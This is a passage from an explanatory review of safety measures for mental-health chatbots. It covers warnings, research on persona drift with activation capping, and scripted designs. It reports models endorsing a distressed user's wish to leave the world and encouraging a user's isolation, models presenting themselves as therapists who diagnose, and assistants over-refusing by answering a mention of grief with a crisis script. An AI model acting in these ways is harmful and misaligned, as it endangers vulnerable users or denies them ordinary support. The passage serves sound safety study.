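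The effects on real behaviour are probably smaller. Students read a warning to contact professionals when distress was severe, then answered a questionnaire on whether they would do so. Part of the trust measure was whether they recognised the chatbot's limits, which the warning had just described. No student talked to a chatbot or had to book an appointment. Someone who has confided in an assistant every night for a month may pay far less attention to a sentence on the opening screen. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the warning when a user mentions severe distress, self-harm or a medical decision.

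A false privacy promise could also do harm, because promising privacy makes people more willing to use the chatbot. A warning doesn't stop the assistant from contradicting the warning ten messages later.

### Drift in emotional conversations

Emotional conversations can move a model away from its usual character even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Lu and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, found a way to measure this shift inside three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

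Researchers instructed each language model they studied to play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and recorded its average internal activity as it answered the same 240 questions. They repeated this with the model behaving normally. They then subtracted the characters' average from the normal average to get a direction in the model's internal activity, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual helpful character.

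Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This drift occurred with each of the three models that played the user.

The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position. Disclosures of emotional vulnerability tended to move the model away from its role, and practical questions tended to bring it back. This fits the SIM-VAIL finding that a calmer message from the user made the chatbot's next reply much safer.

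Models further from their usual character were more likely to answer harmful requests, although drift can also lead to a harmless character, such as an angel. In one conversation, a simulated user who had grown attached to Llama said they wanted to leave the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea. In another, Qwen promised to be with a user forever as that user cut off contact with everyone else.

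#### Limiting drift from inside

The researchers reduced drift with a method called activation capping. It leaves the model alone while it is close to its usual character and pushes it back when it strays too far:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the model's internal activity at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If *v* has length 1 and τ is 5, the formula leaves activity at position 7 unchanged and moves activity at position 2 up by 3 units to 5. The researchers set τ near the average position of the model's normal replies and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

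Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability, including one of emotional intelligence. That reduction was measured on prompts designed to make the model adopt a harmful persona. For emotional conversations, the evidence is a few case studies in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap in place. The capped Llama recognised signs of serious distress and encouraged contact with other people, and the capped Qwen remained supportive while suggesting the same. Lu and colleagues do not claim that these replies were ideal.

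None of the three models was among the most capable available, and real people may not behave like the simulated users. A company that builds its app on another firm's closed model cannot use the method, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

A model can also overstep while staying in its usual character. When the researchers pushed two models that had not yet had assistant training towards the Assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as supportive professionals, including therapists. A calm, helpful assistant may still tell a user that she has bipolar disorder. Capping could help prevent a model from becoming someone's only companion, but developers still need other controls against diagnosis.

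### Scripts, flexibility and over-refusal

A fully scripted assistant is easier to control than a language model but less able to respond to what a person has said. As a compromise, the generative Woebot and Vossen's assistant both used the model for ordinary conversation and added fixed material or rules for riskier subjects.

*AROMA* (2026) describes a looser control that guides which role an AI supporter takes at each turn but doesn't write its sentences. In the study, this brought the pattern of roles closer to that of human supporters than instructions alone did. The paper warns that adapting too closely to a user's language can seem like insincere mimicry. An assistant that resembles human supporters is also not necessarily safe, so this method could supplement a crisis procedure but not replace one.

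Tight limits can cause over-refusal, in which an assistant declines or deflects when ordinary support would be safe and useful. For example, a woman who mentions that her brother died by suicide ten years ago may want to talk about his birthday. If the word "suicide" triggers a fixed message and a helpline number, the assistant has treated her grief as an emergency and ignored what she said.

Ending a conversation abruptly can be worse for someone in danger. When Clare detected a safety concern, it directed the user to crisis services and blocked further use of the app. Blocking use prevents the chatbot from making the situation worse, and a clinician might reasonably prefer it if the chatbot is known to respond badly. But like any withdrawal, it helps only if the user then contacts someone else.

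Removing refusals is no solution either, since doing so usually made replies riskier in Goel and colleagues' experiment.

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by restricting what an assistant does rather than what it will discuss. For example, an assistant that is barred from diagnosing users can still explain depression. Fixed text is most valuable where small errors matter a lot, such as in a crisis number. The model can include that number in a reply that also responds to the person, so the woman remembering her brother could learn where to find help and still talk about his birthday.
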